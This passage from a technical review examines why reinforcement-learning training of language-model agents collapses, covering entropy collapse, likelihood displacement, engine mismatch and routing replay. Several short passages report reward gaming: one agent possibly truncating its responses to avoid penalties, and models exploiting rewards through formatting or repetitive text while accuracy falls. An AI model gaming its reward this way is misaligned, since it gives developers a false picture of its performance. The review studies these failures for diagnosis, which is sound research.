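Jian and colleagues describe this failure without explaining it. The penalty may have made acting less attractive than not acting. In their question-answering task, a truncated response scores zero and does not count as a violation, so an agent that expects penalties could do better by never finishing its response. The insulin agent had a similar incentive to end its episodes early. Jian and colleagues did not test whether this explains the shopping run.

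The second run used GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises the parts of the reward separately before adding them up. Its success rate also fell, from 68.8% to 40.2%, but for the opposite reason. Its attempts became shorter and ended before the purchase. The paper calls this run "outcome-only" in one place, but its appendix lists a process cost among GDPO's signals. Both runs that collapsed therefore seem to have penalised bad steps.

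### Reversing the credit for a bad step

The proposed correction, C3, leaves the reward alone and changes the advantages afterwards. A set of rules finds the turns with invalid commands or repeated searches. If a token in such a turn has a positive advantage, C3 replaces it:

new advantage = −confidence × severity × old advantage.

Confidence is the average probability the model gave to that action's tokens. Severity is 1 for an invalid command or an exact repeat and 0.5 for a near repeat. With an old advantage of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9, an exact repeat gets a new advantage of −0.72 and a near repeat gets −0.36. Negative advantages and all other turns stay the same.

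In one PPO run, 29% of the tokens in these bad turns had a positive advantage, so the update made those tokens more likely.

| Method | Success earlier | Success late in training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with process reward | 69.0% | 11.2% |
| GDPO | 68.8% | 40.2% |
| PPO with C3 | 66.2% | 60.8% |
| GDPO with C3 | 71.4% | 70.0% |

C3 also raised the best success rate reached during training from 67.4% to 70.8% with PPO and from 68.8% to 71.4% with GDPO. These gains are small for a test of 500 requests, where a single score has a standard error of about two points, and each score is the best of many checkpoints. The collapses are far too large for sampling error to explain. But the late-training comparison leaves out PPO without a process reward, so it doesn't show whether C3 prevents collapse in general or only collapse caused by the process reward.

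On seven question-answering benchmarks, C3 raised PPO's average accuracy from 47.8% to 50.2%, while the process reward lowered it to 47.1%. Although the process reward penalised repeated searches, it made the agent repeat them more often, in 0.47% of 51,713 questions compared with 0.16% for plain PPO and 0.06% with C3. When the correction used each token's own probability as the confidence instead of the average over the action, accuracy ended below that of PPO without any correction.

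### When the answers become too similar

*Entropy collapse* is a rapid loss of variety in what the model writes. Some loss is normal, because a model that has learned which answers work should choose them more often. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to such runs:

performance = −a × e^H + b,

where H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, for example, performance rises from 43% at an entropy of 1 to 60% at an entropy of 0, and then there is no entropy left to trade for further gains.

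*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the link between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task, so entropy is a poor substitute for a test score. It traces the collapse in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages. This makes sense, because each update that strengthens an answer the model is already likely to give takes probability away from the alternatives.

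Low entropy slows learning in two ways. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) reports that entropy limits the size of the gradient, much as it did for the agents that committed to one action too early. With GRPO, similar answers also tend to earn identical rewards, which give no learning signal.

Verma blames PPO's symmetric clipping for much of the problem. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one round before the incentive to raise it further disappears, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. Raising only the upper limit to 28% lets rare tokens gain slightly more probability. This was not enough by itself in Verma's search agent, and two other versions of the agent had the opposite problem, in which entropy exploded.

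Other remedies reward variety directly or reuse old data. In preliminary runs for the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a stronger entropy term prevented the collapse better than a weaker one and led to higher test scores. In *Headroom-Drift Replay*, Park and Chang (2026) stored groups of answers with mixed rewards and trained on them again if the policy had not changed too much since. On mathematics problems, entropy collapsed later with this replay than in a run that used more new answers, even when they compared the runs at similar scores.

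### Right answers that become less likely

A model's reward can rise while its correct answers become less probable. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in models that use a search engine to answer questions, and they call it *lazy likelihood displacement*.

At first, the likelihood of correct answers hardly changed as the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120 of one run, the likelihood fell steadily while the reward kept rising and the gradients stayed at a normal size. After step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the run collapsed. The model had begun to write random, meaningless tokens before the collapse was complete.

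The shared advantage helps to explain the slow start. Suppose all eight answers in the earlier example begin with the same good search. The two right answers each push its probability up with a weight of 1.73, and the six wrong ones each push it down with a weight of 0.58. The pushes cancel, so the good search gains nothing. Such overlap is common. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a right answer.

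The decline comes from wrong answers that the network represents similarly to right ones. An update that makes such a wrong answer less likely also makes the right one less likely, which is a form of churn. These updates are larger when the model is less confident. In a softmax policy, the gradient on a token's own score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is nine times as large at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9. As the model's confidence falls, penalties for wrong answers therefore lower the probability of right ones more, which reduces its confidence further.

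To check this, Deng and colleagues applied a single GRPO update to models from different stages of training and measured how the likelihood of the correct answers changed. Between steps 120 and 140, it fell for more than half of the questions. Entropy rose sharply before the collapse, while the length of the answers and the share of valid searches barely changed. An engineer watching only for falling entropy or much longer answers would have missed the problem.

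Their remedy, *LLDS*, adds a penalty when the likelihood of an action falls, and applies it only to the tokens responsible. It stopped the collapse and raised the average score on seven benchmarks by 45% for a model with three billion parameters and 37% for one with seven billion, relative to plain GRPO. Training became stable once the penalty limited the fall in likelihood, so that fall is probably part of the cause. Deng and colleagues also suggest that PPO is comparatively stable in such tasks, but the shopping agent's training collapsed with PPO too.

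### Two programs that disagree about the same model

Training systems usually run the model in two programs. An *inference engine* generates the answers quickly, and a *training engine* computes the gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. This is called *training-inference mismatch*.

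The algorithm then treats the answers as samples from the policy it is updating, although they come from a slightly different one. (PPO's updates had the same bias when a recovery controller chose some of a robot's actions.) Small differences can also add up. If every token's log-probability were off by 0.001 in the same direction, the two engines' probabilities for an 8,000-token answer would differ by a factor of e⁸, or almost 3,000. If the directions were random, the typical difference would be only about 9%.

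*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the mismatch by replacing the ordinary inference engine with VeXact, which gives exactly the same probabilities as the training engine, while keeping everything else the same. With the ordinary engine, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with REINFORCE began to decline after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on competition mathematics from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and a mathematics score of 0.534. GRPO runs on a smaller model, using three seeds, also stayed stable only with VeXact.

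In one of those GRPO runs with an ordinary engine, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the usual estimate of the KL divergence between the old and new policies stayed almost flat. Monitoring that estimate would therefore not have revealed the drop.

The average mismatch between the inference and training engines can be tiny even when a few tokens have very different probabilities in the two. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a single token often triggered a collapse. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine and 0.01 in the training engine, while the other tokens in the same answer differed by about 0.001. The developers filtered out tokens with large differences.

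### More precise numbers

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, traced the mismatch to the number format. Most developers use BF16, which has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. FP16 also uses 16 bits, but its numbers just above 1 are eight times closer together. Its range is much smaller, however, so very large or very small numbers can cause errors.

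They built a test from 1,460 mathematics questions, each of which the starting model already solved in 20% to 80% of attempts, so a sound algorithm should learn to answer almost all of them correctly. With BF16, GRPO's accuracy peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. With FP16 for both training and inference, training was stable and accuracy reached about 99%. Using BF16 for training and the far more precise FP32 for inference also prevented the collapse, but inference took nearly three times as long.

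Every algorithm that collapsed in these tests first showed a growing mismatch. Qi and colleagues do not claim that FP16 is always best, and they expect its small range to need extra care in extremely large models.

The shopping agents were also trained in BF16. Jian and colleagues did not test whether mismatch contributed to the agents' collapses, so it remains a possible cause alongside the process reward.

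### Models that choose among experts

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If the router gives two experts almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it picks, and therefore which weights process the token.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, compared the two engines on answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. About 10% of the routers' choices differed between the engines, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Their method, *rollout routing replay* (R3), records which experts the inference engine used and makes the training engine use them too. This halved the KL divergence between them, to nearly the level of a model without experts. In one experiment,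 plain GRPO collapsed at step 120. They report that R3 prevented collapse and slowed training by about 3%.

Routing also changes when the model learns. In a model with 48 layers, Zheng and colleagues found that one update changed about 10% of the experts that the model used for the same answer. The ratio of a token's new to old probability then jumps around, and GRPO's updates depend on that ratio. Their own algorithm, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

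ratio = (new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)^(1/number of tokens).

Suppose one token in a 1,000-token answer becomes 20 times as likely and the others don't change. GRPO would weight that token by 20, unless clipping applies. GSPO's ratio for the whole answer would be 20^(1/1,000), or about 1.003. GSPO's clipping range is much narrower, at about 0.03% to 0.04% on either side of 1, so it would leave this answer out of the update if the answer's advantage were positive. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned faster.

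Zheng and colleagues found that after a GRPO run collapsed, they often could not rescue it even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings or the questions. Saving checkpoints would still preserve the best model so far, but restarting from one may not lead to further progress.

Researchers disagree about how much routing replay helps. Zheng and colleagues needed an earlier form of it for GRPO to work at all on their model. Verma, who worked with one or a few graphics processors, writes that replay does not fix the instability. *Relax* (2026) reports that R3 cut the mismatch by about 38%, yet the reward followed the same path with and without it. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), R3 may do little in systems that generate answers and train at the same time, because those have other sources of mismatch. These results are compatible if replay helps mainly in runs that would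 otherwise collapse because of routing differences. That would explain the result in *Relax*, where the runs were stable even without replay.

### Why an exact correction can make things worse

An algorithm can correct for mismatch by weighting each token by its probability in the training engine divided by its probability in the inference engine. This removes the bias for that token, but a few tokens with very large weights can dominate the update. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that, for a mixture-of-experts model, their bound on the gradient's error was more than 20 times as large with this exact correction as with none.

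The usual compromise puts a fixed cap on k. Yu and colleagues show that such a cap treats tokens unequally. If p is the token's probability in the training engine,

k = p + (1 − p) × e^ε,

where ε measures how far the engines disagree. In their data, the spread of ε hardly depended on p. With ε = 1, a token at p = 0.1 has a weight of 2.55 and a token at p = 0.99 has a weight of 1.02. A cap of 2 cuts the first and leaves the second alone, although the disagreement is equally unusual in both.

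Their method limits k to 1 + λ(1 − p), so the cap is tighter for tokens with a high probability. With λ = 1, the cap is 1.9 for a token with probability 0.1 and 1.01 for one with probability 0.99. The method had the highest average score of those they compared on five mathematics benchmarks, for each of three mixture-of-experts models. The researchers had to keep the cap from shrinking below the rounding error of the stored probabilities. Without that safeguard, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

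The VeXact researchers came closest to matching their mismatch-free run when they combined a cap on single tokens with a rule that discards whole answers whose total mismatch is large. This throws away some useful data, and the right thresholds are hard to find without an exact engine for comparison.

### Warning signs and first remedies

Verma finds that most failing runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. The catalogue's thresholds are starting points, and several come from a single series of experiments in which a model tried to fix software bugs:

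| Warning sign | When it appeared | Likely problem | First remedies | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05 | Steps 20–50 | Entropy collapse | Higher upper clipping limit, entropy bonus, lower learning rate | Mainly one 14-billion-parameter model on software bugs |
| Training is stable for about 80 steps while entropy slowly falls | Collapse at steps 80–200 | Learning rate stays too high | Gradually lower the learning rate | Software-bug series only |
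| Answers get longer but no more accurate | Steps 100–200 | The loss favours long answers | Average the loss within each answer first, cap the length | Software-bug series only |
| Rewards within each group become identical | Steps 30–80 | No learning signal | Change the questions or the sampling | No single run named |
| Reward holds or rises, but a separate judge's score falls | Steps 50–150 | The model exploits the reward with repetitive text | Stronger penalty for leaving the original model, repetition penalty | No single run named |

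Verma suggests acting when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, or when the KL divergence from the original model exceeds about 0.5. A sudden jump in gradient size or a growing share of badly formatted answers is also a bad sign. An instant crash usually points to a wrong setting, such as using GRPO's clipping limit of 0.2 with GSPO.

No single metric reveals every failure. In the search runs by Deng and colleagues, entropy rose before the collapse, and the gradients looked normal while correct answers were already losing probability. In the shopping run, the clearest sign was the share of responses truncated at the length limit. A more complete dashboard would also track the likelihood of correct answers, the share of truncated responses, and the largest disagreement between the two engines as well as the average.

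### What a reward curve leaves out

A high score doesn't show how easily training could go wrong. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026), Zhang, Yao and colleagues disturbed training runs to see whether they recovered. On the simulated HalfCheetah, PPO, soft actor-critic and TD3 had comparable returns before the disturbance. After a single brief jump in the learning rate, PPO collapsed permanently, while the other two continued training.

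The audit also covered small GPT-2 language models, but they were trained to predict text, without reinforcement learning. For larger models, Zhang and colleagues rely on published accounts of interrupted training, also from before any reinforcement learning. They found that several internal measurements drifted together before a collapse, but only by looking back at runs whose outcome they knew. The experiments support the general point that performance and stability do not always go together, but they do not show how fragile a language model is during GRPO.

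Reward can also rise while accuracy falls if the reward counts something besides correct answers. In the question-answering task by Jian and colleagues, an agent that searches first earns 0.2 for giving any answer and another 1 if the answer is right. Suppose it answers half of the questions and gets 45% of all questions right. Its average reward is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.55. If it later answers every question but gets only 40% right, its average reward rises to 0.2 + 0.40 = 0.60.

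Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In a more extreme case from the catalogue, a model earns the full reward for correct formatting but gets every answer wrong. Qualities that the reward does not measure can also decline while accuracy improves. For example, a reward that checks only the final answer does not measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence predicts whether it is right. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that models with a more severe entropy collapse were also worse calibrated.
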